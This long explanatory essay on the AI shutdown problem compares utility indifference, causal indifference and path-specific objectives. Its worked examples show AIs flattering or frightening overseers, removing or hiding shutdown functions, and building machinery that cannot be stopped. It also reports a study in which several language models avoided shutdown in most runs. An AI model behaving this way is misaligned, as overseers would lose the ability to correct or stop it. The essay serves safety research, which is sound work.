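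Vigilance matters because of a simple theorem. Suppose an AI always obeys shutdown requests, the person is vigilant, and the AI is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least zero. Then the person's expected utility is at least zero. Wherever continuing looks worse than stopping, the person asks for shutdown and the AI stops. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the person's expected utility can't fall below what shutdown would have given. The caution condition rules out an AI that makes itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person has no good moment to switch it off.

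Propositions 16 and 17 apply this to the two kinds of indifference.

| Assumption or result | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Stays vigilant under every first action the design might choose | Stays vigilant under the policies the design selects |
| Ability to obey | Survives whatever the AI does first | At least one obedient policy exists |
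| Requests | Always possible, and never certain | No assumption |
| Caution | Holds for every policy | Holds for the policies the design selects |
| Result | The AI obeys the requests that arise under its policy | The AI would obey any request |

Carey and Everitt call the first row a bridging assumption, and the argument depends mostly on it. The propositions prove that the AI will obey, but not that the person will make the right requests after hearing from the AI, which is the point in dispute. In the example above, the AI obeys perfectly, but the bridging assumption is false.

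Carey and Everitt prove that if there is any chance that the person fails to be vigilant, then for some set of preferences the AI does worse than shutdown, by as large a margin as one likes. Their proof varies how much the person loses in those lapses while keeping the pattern of requests fixed. A rare lapse is therefore acceptable only if the people relying on the AI know roughly how much they could lose from it.

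Carey and Everitt propose a fourth algorithm that makes vigilance, caution and obedience explicit constraints on what the AI may do. If any policy meets all three, the algorithm finds a safe one. But checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the person's true utility function, and designers who had that could tell the AI to maximise it. Carey and Everitt therefore treat the constraints as a target for approximate methods. They suggest indifference, which could remove the incentive to lie, as well as AI advisers that debate a plan and tools for detecting lies inside a model.

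### Stability

Path-specific objectives depend on a similar assumption, called stability, that actions not aimed at the protected state are unlikely to harm it. A state can be stable and still easy to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet.

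They also borrow the distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks from computer security. A website that makes users type out a confirmation before they delete their files prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop a saboteur. Removing an AI's incentive to manipulate helps with systems protected in this way, where accidents are rare but deliberate attacks are easy.

A single harmful side effect shows that a state is unstable. The quick slanted report shows this for the manager's answer, and the recommender simulation showed it for tastes that drifted under any recommendations. Showing that a state is stable is much harder. If a deliberate act can harm a person's beliefs, an AI could perform the same act for another reason and cause the same harm. Anything open to manipulation is therefore unstable under some possible behaviour. Designers need to know whether the AI will have an unrelated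 reason to behave that way, which depends on its task, the people it deals with and the options it can find.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this and describe stability as an empirical matter of degree. They find it most plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that calculates a reward, and for states that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political opinions, because most people often hear rival arguments and can think critically about them. But they also note that the posts a user finds most interesting, given their present outlook, may be the same posts that would radicalise them. In that case, a recommender designed only to interest the user would still radicalise them.

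This case is awkward for the method because Farquhar and colleagues used political opinions as their example of a stable state. A system that chooses thousands of posts for the same person by a single rule can change an opinion that stray remarks would not. Carey's thesis discusses several possible uses of the method, including protecting users' opinions and preventing self-fulfilling predictions. Carey concludes that for all of them, nobody yet knows when the protected variable will withstand unintended influence.

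### When another variable stands in for the protected one

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that an AI's unintended influence on a protected variable can be systematic rather than random if that variable is correlated with something else that affects the score.

In one example, a mobile game company matches a new player against a skilled opponent who carries an expensive item. The player loses, concludes that the opponent won because of the item, and buys it. To discourage this, designers could score the AI that chooses opponents on what the player would have bought if the match had not changed how the player ranks the items.

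Suppose the game has a longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but is no better, and the player knows this at the start. Losing to either weapon teaches the player that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. If the AI is scored as though the player's ranking of the two swords had not changed, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match. The design works in this case because the AI gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

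If the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace, a player who watches a skilled opponent use the mace starts to learn how to fight with one, so the match changes the player's skill and ranking together.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Skill learned | Player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Weapons equal | Sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace better | Mace | Mace |
| Mace, with the ranking held at its original value | Weapons equal | Mace | Never observed |

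The design needs a prediction for the last row, but the AI has no data on it. Two explanations fit the first two rows equally well. Under the first, players buy whatever they rank highest, so the player in the last row buys the cheaper longsword and the design works. Under the second, players buy whatever they have learned to use, so that player buys the mace. An AI that uses the second explanation matches new players against maces exactly as an uncorrected AI would. Because its predictions don't use the ranking, the AI has no incentive to change it, but it still does every time.

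An error in estimating the path-specific score can restore the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent, even though it doesn't restore the AI's incentive to influence the protected variable.

More data may help, but Armstrong and Gorman doubt it will do so reliably. Players who learn to use the mace without coming to overrate it are rare and probably unusual in other ways. One might be an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of every player on this artist's behavior. Armstrong and Gorman expect that when the protected variable and the rest of the score share information, the design will generally leave some of the manipulation in place, make the AI unpredictable, or both.

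They suggest that Armstrong's earlier approach, which ties the score to a random future event, could solve this problem. The event is independent of everything the AI can affect now, so no other variable can serve as a proxy for it. This removes the correlation but doesn't prevent side effects. An adviser whose compensating payment depended on a random event would still send the slanted report if that were less work.

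In the comments on the post, a researcher who had helped define the incentive said their group had renamed it an *instrumental* control incentive, to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger went further, because the AI could learn to behave as if it were manipulating that specific variable.

The example depends on the AI having to learn the score from what real players do. A simulator that could set the ranking and the skill separately would fill in the missing row. Even then, if skill does drive purchases, the AI has a genuine incentive to teach players to use maces, which raises their ranking of the mace as a side effect. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the designers also meant to protect players' skill.

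### Influence through whatever the design leaves out

A design protects only the variables its designers thought to include. Suppose that after deciding on the project, the manager also decides whether to give the adviser a second project worth 6 points to it. She does so with probability 0.2 after a plain report and 0.7 after one that flatters her judgement. Flattery lowers the score by 1. The designers have protected only the first decision, by holding her chance of approval at 0.5.

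| What the objective protects | Plain report | Flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the first project | 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2 | 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.2 |
| Both decisions | 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2 | 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 |

When only the approval is protected, the adviser flatters her. Unlike the slant in the quick report, the flattery comes from an incentive to win her trust, because trust leads to the second project and nothing in the objective blocks that path. Her trust may also make her more likely to approve the first project, so the adviser can influence the protected decision through her trust, which is not protected.

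Carey and Everitt find the same gap in their own, stricter standard. An AI that obeys, is cautious and keeps a person vigilant about shutdown can still influence the person's mood, preferences and instructions about other matters. The standard requires only that the AI do enough good to make up for this, since a vigilant person would otherwise shut it down. In their example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

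The natural response is to protect more of the manager's mind. Protecting their trust covers every way of winning it, which a list of forbidden tactics can't do. But designers still have to decide which parts of a person's mind to list as protected, and where one part ends and another begins. Farquhar and colleagues count both this and the ethical question of what ought to be protected as open problems.

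Protecting every channel of influence can make an AI useless. In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman redraws the game example so that the player's knowledge is protected as well as the ranking, which removes the problem with the mace. He then points out that if designers keep finding and protecting more channels, the AI becomes less and less able to do anything that raises purchases. Choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result. Similarly, an adviser whose score leaves out all its effects on the manager has no reason to tell her anything useful.

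### The case for removing the incentive anyway

Supporters argue that these designs remove the most dangerous kind of influence, in which an AI uses all its ability to find whatever will change a person's mind. Nobody in this dispute claims that removing the incentive makes every message harmless.

Suppose the adviser can word its report in 1,000 ways, ten of which would badly mislead the manager into approving. An adviser scored on her approval looks for one of those ten, and gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. An adviser with no incentive to influence her picks whichever wording takes the least work. If the work a wording takes is unrelated to whether it misleads, this adviser will pick one of the ten only 1% of the time. Becoming more capable only makes it better at saving work.

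The same point holds for a single slanted report. With the original score, the extra approvals are worth 4 points, so the adviser slants its report whenever this lowers the rest of its score by less than 4. With any of the corrections, it slants the report only if this leaves its score unchanged or raises it.

Holtman gives a case in which this changes what a recommender shows. The recommender suggests five posts in a row, and the user either clicks on the next one or leaves. Users click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas so much that they click on every panda post after that. Five panda posts therefore get an average of 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks, against about 0.97 for five cat posts, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the score holds the user's opinions fixed, it gives each panda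 post a 40% chance of a click and the series an average of only about 0.66 clicks. The recommender then shows cats and has no incentive to create an obsession with pandas.

Accidental influence should also be easier to correct, because the AI has no reason to look for a way around a penalty. Suppose the designers notice that the adviser with a path-specific objective slants its report to save work, and they deduct 2 points for leaving out the risks. The slanted report then scores 4 and the plain one 5. The late appendix that got around a penalty earlier also scores 4, because it lowers the score by 1 and the approvals it wins count for nothing. An adviser with the original score would still slant the report after the same deduction, for an expected score of 8 against 5. If the designers raised the deduction far enough to stop that, it would use the late appendix instead.

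An AI also has no reason to hide influence that it doesn't benefit from. If the manager starts checking the risks herself, the adviser that only wants to save work gains nothing by finding another way to mislead her about them.

These arguments are strong when the AI misleads people only by accident. They weaken if misleading wordings tend to be easier to produce, which is plausible, since warnings and qualifications take effort to write. In that case the figure of 1% could be far too low. The arguments also weaken if another variable stands in for the protected one, because the AI may then find a new route to the same influence after each correction, much as if it were searching for one. Correcting the problem also requires somebody to notice it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were very poor at judging how much of what a persuader told them was inaccurate, so designers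 can't rely on the person being misled to report it. They would have to compare decisions across many people or check the messages independently.

Holtman prefers to write that these methods *suppress* an incentive rather than remove it. Armstrong and Gorman argue more bluntly that such methods often still allow a bad policy and remove only part of the incentive towards it.

### What evidence would decide between the two views?

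Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how often an AI's other aims will lead it to influence people harmfully. Researchers could answer that question with experiments.

The most telling experiment would be to train models of increasing ability on the same task, some with an ordinary score and some with a corrected one, and measure how much each model shifts the decisions of the people it deals with. A control group would receive plain messages from a fixed source, to show how much those decisions vary anyway. If the corrected models' influence stayed close to the control group's baseline as ability rose, while the ordinary models' influence grew, the defenders would be largely right. If both grew together, removing the incentive would have done little.

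Unrelated side effects should push people towards approval in some tasks and away from it in others. If corrected models kept pushing people towards the answer that the original score would have rewarded, that would suggest a stand-in variable, like the player's skill with a mace, or a tendency for easy messages to be misleading. Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by adding a small reward for complete reports. If the influence came from saving effort, the reward should make it disappear. If the model found another way to produce the same shift, Armstrong and Gorman's explanation would look more likely.

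To test the bridging assumption, researchers would need decisions with a known right answer. They could ask people who had read the AI's messages whether to stop it, ask the same question of reviewers with full access to what it had done, and count the cases in which only the reviewers said to stop it. Each such case would be a lapse in vigilance, at least by the reviewers' standard, and the resulting harm would show whether the lapses were tolerable.

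Existing experiments don't settle this question. Farquhar and colleagues used simulated users, and Sahbane and colleagues used very small games. Neither tested whether a capable model with many ways to do its job tends to choose one that misleads a real person. Farquhar and colleagues suggest studying this kind of side effect in agents trained on path-specific objectives, because an incentive over the protected variable can't explain whatever influence remains.

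## Can indifference create new incentives of its own?

The harmful side effects described so far came from an AI's other aims, such as saving work, but the correction itself can also give an AI a reason to influence people. With utility indifference, a compensating reward raises the score for every refusal to the score the adviser expects in cases where the manager approves. The adviser can therefore raise its overall score by changing the cases in which the manager approves.

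### Provoking a correction after bad luck

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a second AI, or subagent, and then sleeps until the work is over. The subagent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, each amount equally likely, and can turn each unit into one paperclip. It can also press a button that changes the goal from paperclips to staples, and it can always make 42 staples.

A subagent that never presses the button makes 5.5 paperclips on average. The AI could instead build one that presses the button only when it draws 5 or less. The draws without a press then run from 6 to 10 and average 8. After a press, the payment subtracts the 42 points expected for staples and adds the 8 expected for paperclips, so the AI's expected score is

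0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (42 − 42 + 8) = 8.

The score has risen from 5.5 to 8, but the average number of paperclips has fallen from 5.5 to 4, because the subagent makes none half the time. If the subagent pressed the button on every draw except 10, the AI's expected score would be 10.

An AI can do the same thing with a person in place of the button. Suppose an approved project is equally likely to be worth 14 or 6 points to the adviser, which learns the value after sending a plain report but before the manager answers. It can then give up 1 point to send an alarming follow-up that makes her refuse. If it never does this, its expected score is 10. If it alarms her about every 6-point project, she approves only projects worth 14, and the payment raises the adviser's score for refusals to 14 as well. The payment also covers the point lost on the alarm, because the adviser loses that point only when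 she refuses.

The manager now approves a quarter of the projects instead of half, and many of her refusals reflect the adviser's bad luck rather than the project's risks. In the shutdown button case, the AI would gain by frightening its overseers after every setback. Soares and colleagues describe this weakness in their formula.

Fixing the weight of each outcome in advance doesn't help. Arbital describes an AI that gives 75% of the weight to its expected score if a button isn't pressed and 25% to its expected score if it is, whatever the real probabilities are. In the example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which would greatly lower the AI's normal score. The AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid never hits in the futures where the button isn't pressed, so the AI behaves as if it had cut the risk from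 99% to 25%. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

### Why an intervention removes the gain

These schemes work because the score uses an ordinary conditional expectation. E[U_N | no press] averages only over the futures in which the button isn't pressed, so the AI can raise it by arranging for the button to be pressed in bad futures. Causal indifference instead uses E[U_N | do(no press)], which averages over all futures, with the rule for the button replaced by "no press" in each, so the AI can't exclude the bad ones.

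| Adviser's plan | Expected score given that she approves | Expected score under do(approve) | Expected score under do(refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm her | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Alarm her about 6-point projects | 14 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

A causally indifferent adviser adds up the last two columns. It gets 10 if it leaves the manager alone and 9 if it alarms her, so it leaves her alone. For the sleeping AI, the paperclip term is 5.5 no matter what rule the subagent follows for pressing the button.

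Designers can also correct the compensating reward by calculating it from what the AI knows at the time of the refusal. An adviser that knows a project is worth 6 then receives only 6 after a refusal, so it gains nothing by provoking one. The sleeping AI gets around this rule because it doesn't know what the subagent drew, so its estimate is still 8.

Armstrong's random event, which very occasionally blocks the button's signal on the wire, also solves the problem with the sleeping AI. The payment then equals the number of paperclips expected after a blocked press. Presses happen only after draws of 5 or less, which average 3, so the expected score is again 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5.

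### Acting as if an event could never happen

An AI with this random event plans as if every press will fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of behaviour effective disbelief. The AI acts as if an event Z could never happen, although its beliefs about Z are accurate. To produce the behaviour, designers give the AI its normal reward R if Z doesn't happen and a constant c if it does. If Z has probability z, the expected reward is

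z × c + (1 − z) × E[R | not Z].

If the AI can't influence z, its choices affect only the last term, so it picks the policy that would be best if Z were impossible. Like an oracle's erasure event, Z has to be unriggable, or the AI could gain by changing Z's probability.

In the wristband example, designers could make the robot act as if a human always checks people's IDs, even though this happens only one time in a hundred. Under that assumption, giving a wristband to someone who looks under age leads to a fine and no sale two times in three, and a sale one time in three, for an expected score of −1/3. Withholding the wristband scores 0, so the robot screens people properly without designers having to change the size of the fine.

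The drawback is that such an AI will bet against Z at any odds. Someone certain that a coin can't land heads would stake everything they own on tails to win a penny. An AI that receives c whenever Z happens will bet against Z in the same way, because losing the bet doesn't lower c.

Utility indifference has the same effect, since it makes an AI plan as if nobody will press the shutdown button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) describes a bet in a sealed container. The bet leads a researcher to make one extra paperclip if nobody presses the button, and to destroy a million paperclips if somebody does. The AI accepts the bet no matter how likely a press is, even though the bet can't affect whether anyone presses the button.

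The adviser would accept a bet that wins it 0.1 points if the manager approves and loses it 1,000 if she refuses. The payment after a refusal rises by enough to cover the loss, so the adviser expects 10.1 points with the bet and 10 without it. Few people will offer an AI a literal bet on its own shutdown, but many ordinary plans have the same structure. An AI that starts a chemical process only it can stop safely is betting that nobody will switch it off halfway through.

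Causal indifference limits the odds an AI will accept when betting on whether it will get a shutdown request. It gives the two cases equal weight, so if both of the AI's rewards count paperclips, the AI accepts a bet only when it would gain more in one case than it would lose in the other. It won't risk a million paperclips to gain one. But it will accept a bet that gains two paperclips if there is no request and loses one if there is, even if the probability of a request is 0.9 and the bet therefore loses 0.7 paperclips on average.

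### Ignoring useful evidence

An AI that ignores its own influence on a decision may also ignore evidence about what the decision will be. In the earlier coin example, an AI using Taylor and Olah's rule makes paperclips whichever way the coin lands. If a paperclip followed by a press scores 1.1 and a staple without a press scores 1, this AI averages 0.55, while an AI that chose based on the coin would average 1.05.

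One can defend this behaviour because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designers wanted the AI to ignore effects that run through the button. But they probably also wanted it to react sensibly to what people are about to do. If an AI sees its overseers discussing whether they gave it the wrong goal, we would like it to start winding down safely before it does more damage. An AI that gives no weight to signs of a coming shutdown will carry on as usual until the request arrives.

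Conditional expectations would let the AI use this evidence, but would also let it gain by provoking corrections after bad luck. A possible compromise is to update the weight of each decision on the AI's observations but not on its actions. The AI can then use the result of the coin flip, since the coin has already landed, but an AI that expects such updates may have an incentive to prevent them.

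Taylor and Olah's rule may have a further problem, though Arbital presents it only as a suspicion. An AI that can't account for the true correlation between the button and everything else might give the real world a near-zero probability. For example, if a warning light comes on only after a press, an AI that imagines the light and the button as unconnected could treat what it sees as almost impossible.

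### Can an indifferent AI bet sensibly?

Audere shows that the problem of bad bets extends beyond one formula. The proof concerns an AI with a score U and an event such as a shutdown, and it uses two conditions.

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the AI prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected U when the event happens, and also a higher expected U when it doesn't, the AI prefers that action, even if it changes how likely the event is.

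An AI that met both conditions in every situation would have circular preferences. Audere proves this with a story about a war between Northland and Southland. The AI can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive peacemaker, so the country he visits will probably surrender. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Score if Northland wins | Score if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected score |
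|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, sane betting favours the bet on Southland, by 0.8 to 0.1. Weak indifference then favours sending him to Southland with the same bet, because that saves the fee and scores 0.1 more whoever wins. Once he is going to Southland, sane betting favours a bet on Northland. Weak indifference then favours sending him to Northland with that bet, which brings the AI back to where it started.

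The designs discussed so far avoid the circle by giving up sane betting. If a Northland victory stands for "no shutdown request", an AI with utility indifference sends the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland, because it plans as if Northland will win. A causally indifferent AI gives each victory half the weight, so it scores both bets without a fee at 0.5 and both bets with a fee at 0.4. Both AIs get a real expected score of 0.1 when they could have had 0.8. Using interventions instead of conditional expectations doesn't avoid the result, because the two give the same numbers in this story.

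Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates weak indifference with a deliberately bad argument for not paying tax. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because it ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The designers of an indifferent AI want it to ignore its effect on the probability of a shutdown in the same way.

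### Which condition should designers give up?

One option is to give up indifference. A commenter on Audere's post argues that an AI should want to shut down whenever its users want it to. Another replies that if the AI otherwise wants to keep running, it has an incentive to keep its users satisfied. It can do that by being helpful or by misleading them about how helpful it is, which is the problem indifference was meant to solve.

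Giving up sane betting looks more promising, and the condition may be wrong for a corrigible AI anyway. Another commenter imagines an AI tasked with making people more intelligent. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it can release a virus that works faster and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. If a shutdown is very unlikely under either plan, sane betting requires the AI to release the virus, because the condition depends on how likely a shutdown is, not on how the AI made it unlikely. Utility indifference doesn't solve this problem, since the virus would still be faster if nobody could press the button. But the example shows that designers have little reason to insist on sane betting in every case.

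The remaining option is to accept circular preferences, but then someone could charge the AI a small fee for each step around the circle indefinitely.

The proof works for any score that ranks at least one outcome above another. But it shows only that an AI must break a condition in some situation, which it may never meet. Audere recommends looking for designs that break a condition in clear and limited ways. Causal indifference partly does this, because it limits the odds at which the AI will bet, but not the size of the bet. An AI could still risk a million paperclips to win slightly more than a million when a shutdown is almost certain.

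### When will an AI reliably seek or avoid shutdown?

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) starts from an AI's preferences instead of a formula for its score. Suppose an AI can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects what follows only by changing the probability of a press. Thornley proves that an AI that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers to stay on, and reliably try to cause one if it prefers to shut down.

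| Condition | What it requires of the AI |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do next and uses this to judge its present options |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to manipulate the button |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care if probability moves between prospects that it likes equally |
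| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y |

The main step in the proof uses Better Chances. Preventing a press moves probability from an outcome the AI likes less to one it likes more, so the AI prefers to prevent the press. The other conditions rule out reasons that might outweigh this preference.

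In a comment on *The shutdown problem three theorems*, Thornley explains that the AI only needs to lack a preference when the probability of shutdown is the one thing it can influence. It doesn't need to keep that probability constant in every situation.

Even that is difficult. Suppose an AI discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. The six possible short runs and six possible long runs make 36 pairs. Thornley's second theorem assumes that the AI's preferences are transitive, independent of its other options, and complete, meaning that it either ranks any two prospects or likes them equally. Such an AI can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to influence the button.

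A third theorem shows that a patient AI will also make sacrifices to influence the button. If it would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, it may give up the 50 and spend the time preventing a shutdown. Making the AI less patient would reduce this problem but also make it less useful.

Indifference designs avoid these results by violating at least one of the conditions. Thornley points out that Armstrong's compensating term violates Option Set Independence. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips. Compensation then makes a shutdown worth 10 as well. If the AI gets the chance to make 20, a shutdown becomes worth 20. The AI now prefers a shutdown to making 10 paperclips, although neither prospect has changed.

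Causal indifference violates Better Chances. The AI assigns fixed weights to the cases with and without a shutdown request, so it gains nothing by making either case more likely, even if it would score 10 in one and 0 in the other. Thornley thinks an agent probably has to satisfy Better Chances to act even minimally sensibly under uncertainty. A causally indifferent AI violates it only for the shutdown request, but this leads it to accept bad bets about that request.

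### A reply to Thornley

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out an important step, in which somebody asks the AI to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. The dog has one preference before the command and another after it, and the theorem describes only the first kind of preference.

Thorstad adds a first step to Thornley's model, in which a person may request a shutdown. The request is evidence that staying on could be dangerous, so an AI that cares about avoiding a catastrophe may come to prefer shutting down. If it does, Thornley's theorem implies that it will try to bring the shutdown about. An AI that respects people's wishes may also object to overriding a request, which would break the condition that it doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button.

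Some experiments suggest that instructions affect whether a model avoids shutdown. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that carrying on did no significant harm in this task, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do when its actions could cause a catastrophe.

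His reply is convincing for an AI whose values are roughly right, but less so for one like the AI in Carey's example, whose sign error makes it value a harmful plan. Warning that AI about the harm wouldn't deter it. Thorstad responds that people who expect such an AI need to justify that assumption. An AI that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

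The reply also doesn't cover an AI that influences whether the person makes the request, perhaps by hiding evidence that would have led to one, because the person in Thorstad's model decides before the AI does anything. Utility indifference is meant to remove the AI's reason to exert this influence, but it also makes the AI plan as if no request will come. The AI therefore won't use early signs of concern in the way Thorstad's argument requires.

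Thorstad also objects to a method that makes an agent's preferences incomplete. Cullen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Thornley, train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one small grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent often extends the run to collect more coins. The agents trained with the new method choose at random between the two lengths, however many extra coins the longer run offers, so they sometimes give up those coins. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and compares these agents with his tax dodger. Whether the losses are worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist a shutdown.

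### Would an indifferent AI keep its indifference?

So far we have assumed that the AI keeps the objective its designers gave it, but an AI that could rewrite its own code might change that objective. Arbital begins with an AI whose only objective is to make paperclips and which has a shutdown function its programmers added later. If the AI understands that the function will reduce the number of paperclips, it will remove the function, perhaps while hiding that the shutdown button no longer works. The AI will keep the function only if its own objective gives it a reason to.

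Utility indifference gives it no such reason, because the payment can rise to offset the damage. If the refused adviser deletes the code that makes it stop work, its expected score excluding the payment falls from 0 to −5, but the payment rises from 10 to 15, so the total is still 10. If maintaining the code lowers the adviser's score by even 0.1, it will delete the code.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a related weakness in the payment they use when an AI switches rewards. The AI would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the payment. They suggest having the payment subtract slightly less than the full value of the new reward. Suppose the AI expects 10 under the old reward and 5 under the new one, and the payment subtracts only 99% of the 5. Its total after the switch is then 10.05 instead of 10. The extra 0.05 gives the AI a small reason to keep the payment, but also a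 small reason to bring about the switch.

The compensatory reward also depends on an estimate, which the adviser could manipulate. If the adviser could alter the estimator so that it valued an approval at 50, every refusal would earn a reward of 50. The adviser would then gain by corrupting its own estimates, and afterwards by provoking refusals.

An AI that is exactly indifferent gains nothing by removing its indifference. If rewriting the code takes more effort than leaving it alone, the AI will leave it alone. This is weak protection, because the AI could rewrite the code if doing so took even slightly less effort.

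The argument for stability is stronger with effective disbelief. An AI that receives c if Z happens and R otherwise has accurate beliefs and a single, unchanging reward function, so it has no reason to disagree with its later self. Its bets look foolish if we judge them by R alone, but they don't lower the reward it maximises, so it has no reason to rewrite itself to avoid them. This argument fails if the AI learns that Z has happened, because every action, including rewriting its code, is then worth c, and the reward no longer determines what it will do.

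Causal indifference gives the AI a reason to stay able to obey a shutdown request, and therefore to keep its shutdown function. Suppose the adviser scores 10 if no request comes. If one does, it scores 0 if it stops and −5 if it doesn't. Its scores in the two cases add up to 10 with the function and 5 without it. When there is only a single request, the AI also has no reason to abandon the plan later, because the best response is the same before and after the request arrives.

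Repeated requests are harder, because an AI whose weights change with new evidence may have an incentive to lock in its current ones. A commenter on Audere's post who proposes a version of causal indifference suspects that no utility function can represent it. The commenter also considers it an open question whether such an AI would stay consistent if it could modify itself.

Results on simpler learning systems don't answer this question. According to Arbital, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau showed that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. The method values each situation as if the agent will always take the best action next, so an interruption doesn't make the situation seem worse. Q-learning agents can't modify themselves and have no concept of being switched off. A more capable AI would probably understand its own code and the consequences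 of a shutdown.

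## Will an indifferent AI keep people informed and able to correct it?

An adviser that gains nothing by misleading the manager may also gain nothing by telling her the truth. Suppose approval is worth 10 points, the designers hold her chance of approval at 0.5, and slanting a report takes no extra work. A true report, a false report and a blank page then all score 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the work of writing either report takes half a point off its score, both reports score 4.5 and the adviser hands in the blank page.

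Utility indifference and causal indifference rank the three options the same way. Carey and Everitt consider this a weakness of causal indifference because it gives an AI no incentive to inform the person properly. The original adviser at least had to write something, since a manager who receives a blank page will probably refuse the project. An adviser that loses nothing when she refuses doesn't have that incentive.

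### Paying for information

Designers can restore the adviser's reason to inform the manager by rewarding it separately for a good report. How they grade the report determines whether the adviser again has a stake in the manager's decision.

Suppose reviewers who never speak to the manager compare each report with the project's files and award 2 points if it covers all the risks. A true report now scores 5 + 2 − 0.5 = 6.5, a blank page 5 and a false report 4.5. The 2 points don't depend on the manager's answer, so the adviser still has no incentive to influence her. But it now has an incentive to influence the reviewers, so the scheme depends on their ability to spot a misleading report. If the manager did the grading herself, a reassuring report might score higher than a complete one.

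Grading the adviser by results keeps it from gaining by flattery, but can give it a reason to frighten the manager into refusing projects. Suppose the adviser states the probability that a project will succeed, and loses the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the chances are even, an honest forecast of 50% loses 0.25. But only approved projects have an outcome. If the adviser forecasts certain failure, the manager refuses, so nobody can check the forecast and the adviser loses nothing.

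One remedy, based on the counterfactual oracle, is for the company to carry out a small random sample of projects without showing the manager the forecasts, and to score the adviser only on those. Her decisions would then no longer affect the adviser's score, and honest forecasts would score best. But the company would have to carry out some bad projects.

The most direct scheme gives the adviser a score of 10 whenever the manager makes the right decision. The adviser then has a strong reason to tell her what she needs to know, but its score again depends on her answer, so it will steer her towards whatever the designers have defined as right. If their definition counts only the first year's revenue, the adviser gains by hiding a second-year loss. Designers who trusted their definition enough to let the adviser steer her by it would have little need for indifference.

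### Machinery that won't stop

To correct an AI, people also need equipment that works, such as a shutdown button, a channel that carries its signal, and machines that respond to it. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that writes the software for heavy machinery before starting a construction project. The AI can include a function that stops the machines safely when someone presses the shutdown button, or leave it out.

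Suppose leaving it out saves 1 point of work, but machines that keep running after someone presses the shutdown button lower the shutdown score by 1,000 points. These figures are invented, and the compensating reward follows the formula for utility indifference.

| Software | Normal score without a press | Shutdown score after a press | Compensating payment | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
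| Can stop | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Can't stop | 101 | −1,000 | 1,101 | 101 |

The AI leaves the function out. The compensatory reward offsets all 1,000 points of damage and includes the point saved by skipping the work, so the AI scores higher even if someone presses the button.

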